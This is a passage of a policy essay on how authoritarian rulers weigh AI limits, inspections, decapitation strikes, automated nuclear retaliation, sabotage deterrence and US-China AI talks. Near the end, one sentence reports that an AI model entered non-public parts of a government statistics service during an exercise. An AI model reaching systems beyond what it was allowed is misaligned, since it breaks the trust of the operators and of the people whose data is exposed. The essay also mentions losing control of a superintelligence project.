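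Privacy-preserving methods would help much less with undeclared sites. A sealed device can't monitor a building that isn't on the list, so finding those sites would still depend on chip counts, spies, whistleblowers and visits to suspicious places. Some doubts would also remain at declared sites. A meter will sometimes give a strange reading because of a fault or a careless technician, and the other side will want to see more. The ruler must then either refuse, and appear to be hiding something as Saddam did, or agree and lose the privacy that persuaded him to sign.

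Rulers also cannot hide that they are being inspected. Officers and officials will know that foreign equipment sits in the country's most important data centres. A ruler with a firm grip on these people can present the inspections as a fair exchange, because his own inspectors will be in the rival's data centres. If he is already in trouble, his enemies may present them as surrender.

### What each kind of regime could accept

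The table gives a rough judgement of what a ruler would accept if he wanted the limit itself and the other side had the same duties.

| Method | Party-based regime | Personalist regime |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other foreign intelligence | Cannot prevent it | Cannot prevent it |
| Chip counts at commercial data centres | Probably | Probably |
| Limits on connections between chips | Probably | Probably, outside his own security services |
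| Sealed monitoring devices | Possibly, if it helped to build them | Unlikely wherever his guards or police depend on the chips |
| Inspectors living at dedicated training centres | Possibly | Possibly, if the centres are isolated |
| Visits to suspected hidden sites | Rarely, with strict limits | Very unlikely near the ruling circle |
| Private interviews | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Protected whistleblowing to foreigners | Very unlikely | Almost certainly not |

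Party-based and personalist regimes differ less here than the literature on regime types might suggest, because party-based regimes are also very secretive. Their main advantage is that the leader's survival depends less on a particular set of guards and informers, so he can safely open more places to inspectors. Their officials are also more likely to believe an order to cooperate. A personalist ruler's advantage is that he can overrule generals and companies quickly, while Khrushchev, as a party leader, had to persuade his colleagues to accept even three inspections.

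China may be able to accept more inspection than its history suggests. Its regulators already require companies to submit their models for testing, and it has several large commercial AI developers whose data centres could be separated from the army's. After the military purges, Xi may also want an independent check on what his officers have bought, though a foreign check would be humiliating. But if his rule has become more personal, more of the country's computing will serve to protect him and be off limits to inspectors.

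Russia and North Korea have far fewer advanced chips, so they could accept chip counts and inspectors at training centres without giving up much, but their consent would also matter less. Scher and Thiergart note more generally that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

Washington would also object to inspections. American companies would not want Chinese inspectors near their models, and American officials would remember how quickly their predecessors lost enthusiasm for inspections anywhere at any time. Refusing inspectors therefore doesn't show that a ruler is afraid of his own people. Which sites a government refuses to open would be better evidence. A government that worried mainly about its rivals would guard its military data centres most closely, as the Soviet Union guarded its missile factories. A ruler who worried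 mainly about staying in power would be at least as protective of the computers used by his police and bodyguards, even if those computers had little military value.

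## Fear of removal from abroad and the risk of escalation

Foreign governments removed only 16 of the 303 rulers in Svolik's count, but events in early 2026 gave other autocrats more reason to worry. On 3 January, American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Caracas, and on 28 February, an Israeli strike killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. A ruler who thinks he could be next will want weapons that deter foreign intervention, and will judge any limit on AI partly by whether it makes him easier to remove.

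### Nuclear weapons as insurance

For years, studies of nuclear proliferation found that regime type had little effect on whether a country tried to build a bomb. In *Making it Personal*, Way and Weeks (2012) argued that these studies missed an effect because they grouped all dictatorships together. They compared personalist regimes with every other kind of government between 1946 and 2009. For the years up to 1999, they identified personalist rulers using eight questions, such as whether the ruler personally controlled the security forces.

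Scholars disagree about when interest in nuclear weapons becomes a programme, so Way and Weeks used two existing lists of states that pursued them. On the first list, personalist regimes were pursuing nuclear weapons in 7 percent of their years in power, compared with 2.1 percent for other regimes. On the second, the figures were 5.4 and 2.7 percent. After controlling for a country's number of neighbours, material strength and income, they found that the odds of pursuing the bomb in a given year were five to six times as high for personalist regimes as for other regimes.

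Part of that gap could reflect incompetence, because each year of an unsuccessful programme adds to the personalist total. One list, for example, counts Libya as pursuing the bomb from 1970 to 2003. So Way and Weeks also ran a test that counted only the start of each programme. In the simplest version of this test, personalist regimes were about two and a half times as likely to start one in a given year. This evidence is weaker, since the lists contain only 17 and 15 starts, and some estimates are significant only at the 10 percent level.

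Way and Weeks argue that personalist dictators seek nuclear weapons mainly to get around the guardianship dilemma, in which an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow him. A nuclear programme puts military power in the hands of scientists, who can't stage a coup. The weapon deters invasion, and it also discourages foreigners from plotting against the ruler, because nobody knows who would control the bombs after he fell. He also has few colleagues who could object to the expense or the sanctions. Way and Weeks add that the men who become personalist dictators are often narcissists who want the bomb for prestige. To the extent that this is true, promising them safety would do little to change their minds.

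### Would AI insure a ruler too?

Some of this carries over to AI, which could also give a ruler military power without strengthening his generals. But AI is a worse deterrent than a nuclear weapon because outsiders can't easily judge how much damage an AI system could do to an invader. Demonstrating it may also make it less effective, since a government that shows off a cyber weapon helps its target fix the vulnerability that the weapon exploits. Few personalist rulers have enough chips to train leading models, whereas North Korea built a bomb while its people went hungry. AI could still help a ruler catch spies, run air defences and hide missile launchers, which would make him harder to remove even if he couldn't threaten an attacker with ruin.

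The rulers of China, Russia and North Korea already have nuclear weapons, but they worry that a rival's AI might remove this protection by finding their submarines and mobile launchers. James Fearon doubts that it could. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that a well-prepared nuclear power could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its systems off networks, and that an attacker could never test a disarming strike beforehand. If he is right, a nuclear-armed ruler can accept limits on his own AI without becoming much easier to overthrow.

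A ruler without nuclear weapons has no such protection. Way and Weeks's finding suggests that he would resist disarmament in general, but it is weak evidence that he would resist limits on AI, because AI is a poor substitute for the nuclear weapons he wants.

### Why a promise not to overthrow him is hard to believe

Foreign governments could promise not to attack a ruler if he accepts limits on AI. But disarming makes him easier to attack, so the promise becomes less believable just when he starts to need it.

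Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would gain 3 by overthrowing a ruler. While the ruler has his weapons, the rival's losses from attacking would be 5, so it leaves him alone and loses nothing by promising to keep doing so. Once he gives them up, its losses from attacking would be only 1, so it would gain 2 overall by breaking its promise. The promise will hold only if breaking it would also cause the rival more than 2 in other losses, such as lost trust among its allies. The ruler also has to believe that this will be true of the rival's future governments.

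How much this matters depends on how easily the ruler could reverse the limit. A government that ships its centrifuges abroad needs years to replace them, whereas one that agrees to stop training models above a certain size keeps its chips, engineers and existing models, and could resume training within weeks if it felt threatened. A cap on training would therefore expose a ruler much less than nuclear disarmament does, but it would also reassure his rivals less. Handing over or destroying chips would be closer to the nuclear case.

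### What Libya taught North Korea

In December 2003 Muammar Qaddafi announced that Libya would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after secret talks with the United States and Britain. American aircraft flew the most sensitive nuclear equipment to Tennessee. In return, sanctions on Libya ended and foreign oil companies came back. In February 2011 Libyans rose up against him. A month later, after the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, American, British and French aircraft began bombing his forces. Rebels captured and killed him that October.

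Within days of the first bombs falling on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the Americans had persuaded Libya to disarm so that they could attack it later. In 2018 Donald Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed disarming North Korea on the "Libya model", and North Korea threatened to cancel its leader's summit with Trump.

Libya's disarmament offers a less clear lesson than North Korea claims. Libya was years away from a bomb when it gave up its program, and much of its equipment was still in crates, so Qaddafi might not have had one by 2011 anyway. Neither Washington nor London had signed a treaty guaranteeing his rule. The danger to him began with an uprising, after more than seven years of trade and diplomatic respect. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, so Qaddafi's fall can't explain why it built one, but his fall probably strengthened Kim's case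 for keeping it.

His position has hardened since then. When North Korea passed a new nuclear law in September 2022, Kim called its status as a nuclear power irreversible (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). In February 2026 he said that the United States would have to recognise North Korea as a nuclear-armed state before any talks (Davenport, 2026, *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks*). The United States has attacked Iran and Venezuela but not North Korea, which Kim could reasonably take as proof that nuclear weapons protect him. But he also has other protection, including artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China.

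### Iran's nuclear deal and the two wars

Iran stopped short of building a bomb. Under the 2015 deal it shipped out most of its enriched uranium and accepted detailed monitoring in return for sanctions relief. Trump left the deal in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the deal's limits, eventually enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran two days before a planned round of talks with the United States, and American bombers then hit three nuclear sites. A second war began in February 2026 with Khamenei's death.

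Iran was building up its nuclear programme when Israel struck, so its case isn't clear evidence on whether disarmament leads to attack. It does suggest that a government is in the most danger when it is close to having a weapon, because it alarms its enemies but can't yet punish them for attacking. The same could be true of a country that looks close to a decisive advance in AI.

Khamenei's adviser Ali Shamkhani said in October 2025 that, in hindsight, he would have supported building a bomb in the 1990s, according to *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* by the Israeli research institute INSS. By October 2026 influential officials were openly calling for a bomb. In *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb*, Sharifi thinks that Khamenei's death weakened the taboo, since Khamenei had issued the religious ruling against nuclear weapons. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026),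 from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, described growing calls to reconsider membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including from the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader.

Iran had not officially changed its nuclear doctrine by late November. According to Gulf News' *China and Russia oppose change to Iran's nuclear doctrine*, the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that the doctrine still stood and that China and Russia both wanted to keep it. Iran was still barring international inspectors from its nuclear sites. On 5 December Ghanem (2026), in *Iran's Araghchi hints at possible shift in nuclear doctrine*, reported that Araghchi had begun to hint at a change. China and Russia have strategic cooperation agreements with Iran, but neither prevented the attacks, so a ruler elsewhere would be rash to rely on a patron's friendship when accepting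 limits.

### The attacks on Maduro and Khamenei

The United States used more than 150 aircraft to capture Maduro (Kinnard and Price, 2026, *More than 150 U.S. military aircraft were used in the operation*). Two days later he appeared in a New York court on charges that included narco-terrorism. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over in Caracas.

Khamenei was 86 and had ruled Iran for more than 36 years when he died, according to Axios' *Iranian state media confirms Supreme Leader Khamenei is dead* (2026). The Israeli strike that killed him relied on American intelligence, Williams (2026) reports in *'Thought they'd never be caught'*. It also killed the defence minister and the commander of the Revolutionary Guard. By late March, Israel's military counted more than 250 other senior Iranian officials killed since the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets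 Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who was badly injured in the same strike, succeeded him in March and had still not appeared in public by late November.

Both regimes outlived their leaders. Israeli officials themselves described Iran's regime as battered but stable, and more militant men often replaced those who died. So a foreign attack on a leader, unlike a foreign conquest, mainly endangers the leader himself. Some of his insiders may even gain from it, which is one reason they may worry about it less than he does.

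### How much AI helped

Reports credit AI with a part in both operations, but the evidence is better for Iran.

The evidence that the American military used AI in its Venezuela operation comes from unnamed sources. According to ThePrint's *Anthropic's Claude AI model helped fuel US military's Venezuela operation* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the military used Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, through Anthropic's partnership with the data firm Palantir. Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro* reports that Anthropic declined to say whether anyone had used Claude in any specific operation. It is unclear whether the model did more than help staff get through documents.

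Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that their intelligence services had broken into Iranian street cameras, payment systems and security databases, and that a new classified AI platform searched the data for clues to leaders' locations. They called it one of the most consequential advances in espionage of the past decade. In the June 2025 war, their information on some commanders was so precise that Israeli forces redirected missiles in mid-flight.

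These officials belong to the services that carried out the killings, so they have reason to publicize their work. They also described older methods. Israel had recruited informers inside the regime and had watched Khamenei's almost weekly meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year. Khamenei made the strike easier by staying above ground when war was plainly near, even though he had a network of bunkers beneath him. Howard (2026), in *How AI is shaping the war in Iran*, goes further, saying that AI-driven data enabled the strike. A more cautious reading is that AI let Israel use far more of the data it had already stolen. Whichever account is right, other rulers will probably assume that AI made the strike possible.

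Iran's own surveillance helped the attackers. The government had routed the country's internet traffic through a few central points so that it could cut off citizens' access, and the messages of its guards and officials passed through those points too. Cameras and databases that a ruler builds to watch his people may also help foreign enemies track him. In the earlier worked example, police AI cut the risk of an uprising from 0.067 to 0.05. The same system would cancel that gain if it raised the ruler's risk of removal from abroad from 0.10 to about 0.116. This danger gives him a selfish reason to accept some limits on surveillance systems, or at least to connect fewer of them to one another.

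### From better targeting to automatic retaliation

A ruler who thinks foreigners can find him will first try to hide. Iran restricted its guards' use of mobile phones, and the Assembly of Experts met online while Israel bombed its headquarters in Qom. A leader in hiding governs worse because he meets fewer people and hears less of what is going on. Crises also become harder to manage, because rulers now know that gathering their advisers in an emergency may be the most dangerous thing they can do. The strike on Khamenei came when it did because Israel learned that a meeting had moved from the evening to the morning.

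A ruler with nuclear weapons can also try to make sure that killing him wouldn't prevent a nuclear response. He can scatter the weapons, allow officers to fire them if he dies, or arrange for retaliation to follow automatically. North Korea moved in this direction with a 2022 law that left the decision to use nuclear weapons with Kim alone, but said that a strike would follow "automatically and immediately", under a plan prepared in advance, if an attack endangered the command system. Davenport interprets the clause as an attempt to deter a decapitation strike, an attack intended to kill or capture the leadership. American and South Korean forces had simulated such strikes in exercises.

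North Korea's revised constitution, which South Korea published in May 2026, gives Kim Jong Un command of the nuclear forces and allows him to delegate their use to the state's nuclear command organisation. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) treats delegation as a new step and links it to South Korean plans for precision strikes on launchers and leaders. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it much more likely that the provision makes public a wartime arrangement that had existed for years. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* presented automatic retaliation as a new rule, but the clause it quoted is nearly identical to one in North Korea's 2022 nuclear law.

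Delegating launch authority is risky for a ruler who fears his own officers, because anyone who can launch without him has some power over him. Kim seems to have tried to limit this risk. The constitution allows him to delegate but does not require it, and the nuclear command answers to a commission that he chairs. The same constitutional revision took away the Supreme People's Assembly's power to remove him from that post. But the more he disperses his weapons, the more likely some crews are to lose contact with him in a war, and he would then have to trust them or lose the use of their missiles.

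### Russia's Perimeter and the problem of false alarms

The Soviet Union's semi-automatic nuclear retaliation system, Perimeter, entered service in 1985. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders would activate it in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and the system lost contact with the General Staff, authority to launch would pass to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets that would cross the country, transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. The head of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still on duty. In July 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to it during an online quarrel with Trump, who said in response that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

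The Soviet Perimeter system may have made a nuclear war less likely. Leaders who were sure of retaliation even after their deaths had less need to launch at the first sign of an attack, so they could wait to find out whether a warning was false. The Soviets kept the system secret at the time, so it deterred less than it could have.

That benefit depended on a check that may not suit the threat rulers face now. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a serious crisis brings a 2 percent chance of a real decapitation strike, which would cut the ruler's communications nine times out of ten, and a 5 percent chance of losing contact for some other reason, such as a cyberattack or a power failure. If contact is lost, the chance that a strike is really under way is only about 27 percent, so a rule that fired on lost contact alone would usually be wrong.

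If retaliation also requires the detection of nuclear explosions, mistakes become very rare. Suppose sensors detect a real nuclear attack 80 percent of the time and give a false reading once in a thousand. If they detect one, the chance that the attack is real rises above 99 percent. But the missiles that killed Khamenei carried conventional explosives, so a system that waited for a nuclear explosion would not have retaliated. A ruler who fears such a strike has to drop the check that made Perimeter relatively safe or accept that his death might not trigger retaliation.

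AI could make this worse on both sides. An attacker who can find leaders quickly gives them less warning, and a ruler with only minutes to react will prepare the response beforehand. Faster targeting also leaves less time to catch errors. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports concern that officers will rely too heavily on the system's recommendations. In a crisis with a nuclear-armed country, a strike on the wrong communications site could look like the start of a decapitation attempt. When North Korea passed its nuclear weapons law, analysts warned that delegating launch authority in a crisis could raise the risk of a catastrophic miscalculation, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*.

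### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might also attack each other's AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue for threatening to do so. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if any state tried to gain dominance by building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, its rivals would sabotage the project. The methods range from hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs to missile strikes on data centres.

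Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one country's AI project could ruin the others in two ways. The country could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use the system to dominate its rivals. Rivals therefore have good reason to stop the project, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would be fairly easy because large data centres are conspicuous and fragile. A government that expects sabotage should then hesitate to start. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they recommend that governments spell out in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see some of what the centres are doing.

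The proposal has some appeal for an autocrat because he doesn't have to trust a rival's promises or, if he can learn enough by spying, admit foreign inspectors. It also gives the weaker side a veto. Because the United States leads in AI, China and Russia would be more likely than Washington to have a reason to use that veto.

Critics object that the threat could start the war it is meant to prevent. Katzke and Futerman made this argument a few months earlier in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), about races to superintelligence in general. If superintelligence would cancel other countries' nuclear deterrents, those countries would rationally see a rival's project as a threat to their existence. They might attack before it was finished, with a cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a small nuclear one, hoping the conflict would stay limited. The racing government could avoid this risk only if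 its rivals didn't understand the stakes, if it could hide the project, or if the rivals thought they might win. Katzke and Futerman conclude that governments should agree not to race and check that nobody does. They expect verification to be feasible because such a project would look different from ordinary civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe are less optimistic about verification for AI in general.

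Karl Mueller, who also contributed to the work by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, even if they are wrong. A ruler who wrongly expects a rival to gain the ability to disarm his state may attack to prevent it. Mueller also points out that covert sabotage is hard to trace, so threats of punishment may not deter it. This weakens the analogy with nuclear deterrence, because the victim of a nuclear attack would usually know who launched it.

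The threshold for escalation is also vague. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining it among the problems that have no purely technical solution. A nuclear test is a clear event, but a training run differs from the previous one mostly in size, and no one can be sure beforehand which run will produce something dangerous.

### A ruler who takes sabotage for the start of his removal

Hendrycks and colleagues argue mainly in terms of states, but a ruler deciding how to respond to an attack may be thinking about his own survival. If his data centres fail, he has to guess whether the attacker wants to slow his AI development or to disable his police surveillance and communications before trying to overthrow him. The same data centres may support AI training, policing and communications, and intruders who could sabotage a training run could also read his guards' messages.

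Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ruler believes doing nothing about sabotage carries a 60 percent risk of losing power if the sabotage is the start of his removal, and a 5 percent risk if it isn't. Hitting back hard carries a 30 percent risk either way. He will hit back if he thinks the chance that his removal has begun is above about 45 percent. If nuclear weapons make hitting back safer and cut that risk to 20 percent, the threshold falls to about 27 percent. A ruler who already expects to fall has still less to lose, as in gambling for resurrection.

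The history of sabotage is more reassuring than this suggests. The United States and Israel used the Stuxnet computer worm to damage Iranian centrifuges, and its exposure in 2010 did not lead to war. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building, and said nothing in public for more than ten years. Syria's ruler, Bashar al-Assad, denied that it had been a reactor and did not retaliate. In both cases the victim could play down the attack. Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor was public, and Iraq did not retaliate either, but the attack led Saddam Hussein to pursue a bomb in secret and on a larger scale.

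In each of those cases the attacker hit a project and left the ruler alone. But Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and killed its Supreme Leader eight months later, so the next ruler whose facilities fail may act before he knows whether his enemies plan to attack him too. Repeated sabotage of a major AI project would also be hard to hide, since thousands of users and engineers would notice.

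A personalist ruler is probably more likely than a party leadership to misread sabotage, since advisers who fear him are unlikely to tell him that it was aimed only at the computers. But a party leadership may care as much about the party's survival as he does about his own. Katzke and Futerman quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who hoped in a 2024 essay that democracies could use AI to win military superiority and bring about an "eternal 1991". Chinese leaders remember 1991 as the year the Soviet Communist Party lost power, and Xi has often warned officials not to repeat its mistakes.

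### Measures that could lower the danger

The most direct remedy would be a promise to leave national leaders and nuclear command systems off target lists. This would give a ruler less reason to delegate or automate retaliation, which would also benefit his rivals, since they would be the victims of an accidental launch.

An authoritarian ruler would struggle to believe a foreign promise not to target him, because target lists are secret and planners can change them in minutes. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Israeli officials considered striking Khamenei and his advisers before the June 2025 war but set the idea aside because they had agreed with the Americans to prioritise the nuclear programme. His safety therefore depended on their priorities. American presidents have banned assassination by executive order since 1976, yet the United States killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani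 in 2020. A promise that covered only the command systems of nuclear powers would be easier to keep, since breaking it is so dangerous for the attacker, but it would not protect rulers without nuclear weapons, such as Maduro.

A ban on hacking these systems is also weak because spies break into the same networks to learn the other side's plans, and an intruder who can read messages can often block them too. A government that found a foreign program in its command system could not be sure whether it was there to spy or to block messages, and few intelligence services would agree to stop spying on these networks.

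Governments could further reduce the risk of escalation by separating AI development from police and military work. If China trained its largest models in centres that did neither, as it might to make inspections easier, an attack on one of them would be less likely to look like an attack on Xi. Washington would have to do the same, and both governments would be making their most valuable projects easier to attack. After an act of sabotage, the attacker could also privately tell the victim that it had done what it intended and would go no further. This would mean admitting responsibility, and the victim might not believe it, but the message could delay escalation.

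Rulers can reduce the danger from their own side by keeping people in charge of retaliation and requiring more than one kind of evidence before a launch. Biden and Xi's pledge to keep human control of nuclear weapons supports the first measure, but a leader could still give an officer standing orders to fire if contact fails.

Having a successor ready may also protect a ruler, because an attacker gains less by killing someone the regime can replace within days. A party with settled procedures can name a successor fairly safely, but a personalist ruler usually can't, since a strong heir gives his own insiders someone to rally around. Foreigners also have more to gain by killing him, because regimes like his tend to collapse with their leader. Kim can look to his family for an heir. Others in his position may decide that threatening retaliation if they are killed is safer than having a deputy.

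## What authoritarian governments have accepted on AI so far

By December 2026, China and Russia had accepted no limit on AI that would require them to dismantle anything, admit inspectors or disclose what their computers do. Their smaller commitments are easy to overstate because news reports use "agreed" both when a government has endorsed a published text and when two governments have put the same sentence in their separate accounts of a meeting. Reports also use it for the most striking commitment so far, from November 2026, for which the only evidence is the American side's account.

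### The nuclear pledge of 2024

When Biden and Xi met in California in November 2023, they agreed only that their governments would talk about AI risks. Officials held one round of talks in Geneva the following May. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan. The two leaders met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither signed anything, but both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words.

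The pledge covers only the decision to launch. Either country can still use AI to process warnings of an attack, hunt for the other's submarines or recommend targets, and a leader could order a launch because of a false warning from an AI system without breaking the pledge. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia did not match it at the time. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, and the United States and Russia both voted against it.

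Xi's pledge is weak evidence about his motives. It fits the idea that a ruler who fears his generals wants to keep such decisions for himself, but three democracies whose leaders did not fear their generals had already made the same promise.

### Military AI summits and UN votes

Governments that want rules for military AI have pursued them through summits and the UN. The summits, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, produce non-binding statements. The UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, led by Austria, are also non-binding but are meant to lead towards a treaty.

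| Text | China | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit statement, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | Abstained | Against | For |
| Summit statement, Seoul, September 2024 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| UN resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Abstained | Against | Against |
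| Summit statement, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

(The Dutch hosts did not invite Russia to the first summit, which took place a year after it invaded Ukraine.)

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them, and its definition of such weapons is very narrow. China endorsed a short, general text at The Hague but not a more detailed one in Seoul. Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough. It can also block a treaty in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which work by consensus.

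Russia's votes don't fit well with the theory that personalist rulers sign agreements readily because nobody at home will hold them to their word. Russia voted against the 2023 resolution, which was non-binding and mainly asked the UN secretary-general for a report, so Putin could have supported it and then ignored it. North Korea joined Russia and Belarus as the only opponents of a similar resolution in 2024. The war in Ukraine is a likelier explanation for Russia's opposition. Jamming there gives both armies a reason to make their drones more autonomous, which gives Russia a reason to oppose even the first step towards a treaty.

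Regime type doesn't predict support well either. Cuba, a one-party state, has campaigned for a binding ban for years, and Pakistan, where the army has great political influence, called for one in 2013. Neither is a leading developer of military AI. The United States voted for the 2023 resolution under Biden and against the 2025 one under Trump.

### The AI dialogue and the incident channel

In September 2026, during trade talks, China and the United States held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up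 AI safety channel* (2026).

The two announcements match on substance, with small differences. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) schedules the next exchange "by" November, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) schedules it for November. The White House also announced that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government kept calling it AI. The difference in terms hardly matters in itself, but it is a reason to be careful when only one government describes an agreement.

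A ruler gives up little by accepting a notification channel unless he has to use it, and the two governments have not said when that would be. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out on the day of the announcement that nobody had explained which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reported that these points were still unclear, as were who would staff the channel and what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

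Suppose, using invented numbers, that reporting a failure would do a ruler 1 unit of harm through embarrassment, and that hiding it would do him 3 units of harm if the other side found out. He should report it if he thinks the chance of discovery is above one in three. If nobody has defined a reportable incident, he can say afterwards that this one didn't qualify, which might reduce the harm from discovery to 1.5 units. Then he should report only if the chance is above two in three. So defining an incident would make the channel more useful even if nobody enforced the definition.

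A recent American case suggests how hard the definition will be. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026, and said it had no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. It isn't clear whether Washington should tell Beijing about such an event, and it is even less clear that Beijing would tell Washington about a similar one, since a Chinese company that embarrassed the government by disclosing it could be in serious trouble.

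China has also cut off or refused military communication during disputes. It suspended several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If China values hotlines mainly as something to suspend in a dispute, it gives up very little by agreeing to another one.

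Some Chinese commentators want more than the governments announced. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that the two sides define what counts as a major risk, settle which incidents they must report and how quickly, and set consequences for a government that fails to report. This is surprising if Chinese leaders mainly fear exposure at home. It makes more sense if they expect most serious incidents to happen in American laboratories, which have the most advanced models, so that most of the reports would go to Beijing.

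### Did the November talks happen?

Neither government appears to have announced that the November round took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the reporter to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the dialogue doesn't list that topic.

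On 24 November, five days after the leaders met, an opinion article by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described the next round as set for November (Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026)). The commerce ministry had disclosed the first round within days, so the silence into December suggests that the second round was delayed, though the two governments could have met without announcing it.

Abiri welcomes the channel but points out that incident notices only help after something has gone wrong. He thinks the next subject should be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system, and he sees an obstacle in American policy.

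### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, and called it one of the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him describing the agreement in three ways:

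- humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes;
- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions";
- nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

These would restrict an army very differently. The first would affect individual weapons, including a drone that picks its own target after losing contact with its pilot. The last would affect almost nothing, because no army lets software start a major operation. Once a general had ordered an attack, a swarm of autonomous drones could carry it out without breaking the promise.

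The Chinese account contains none of the three. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it always remains under human control, but he does not mention the armed forces. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, whereas it describes a plan to work out how to build a stable relationship as agreed by both sides. Xi had already made the point about control in Washington two months earlier, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). In Trump's account, he and Xi agreed that it was good to have guardrails for AI.

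The two accounts don't contradict each other. The leaders may well have discussed military uses, and Bessent may have described a friendly exchange as an agreement. But the evidence for an agreement is much weaker than the evidence for the 2024 pledge, which both governments published.

If Xi did make the promise, it is slightly odd from the point of view of regime survival that the Chinese account left it out. The promise would support his authority over his generals, so he would have had little reason to hide it. He may think his authority doesn't need an American endorsement, or his diplomats may have refused to let Washington write China's military doctrine. The second explanation would concern relations between the two states and would apply to any kind of Chinese leader.

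### The declaration with Putin

Xi, Putin and Trump also met together on 19 November, and released what they called a Declaration toward Peace. Trump had said that his goal was denuclearisation. The text, published as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four numbered points:

- the three countries commit to reforming the United Nations;
- they plan to produce and supply more refined fuel;
- they stress state consent and respect for the immunities of state officials, and agree that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies "must not abuse their jurisdiction";
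- they reaffirm that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

The peace declaration by Trump, Xi and Putin mentions neither AI nor inspections, and the nuclear dialogue has no date. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that the leaders announced no arms control talks, which Trump had wanted since his first term. Putin acknowledged at a news conference that the declaration set no ambitious goals and said nobody would be forced to comply with it.

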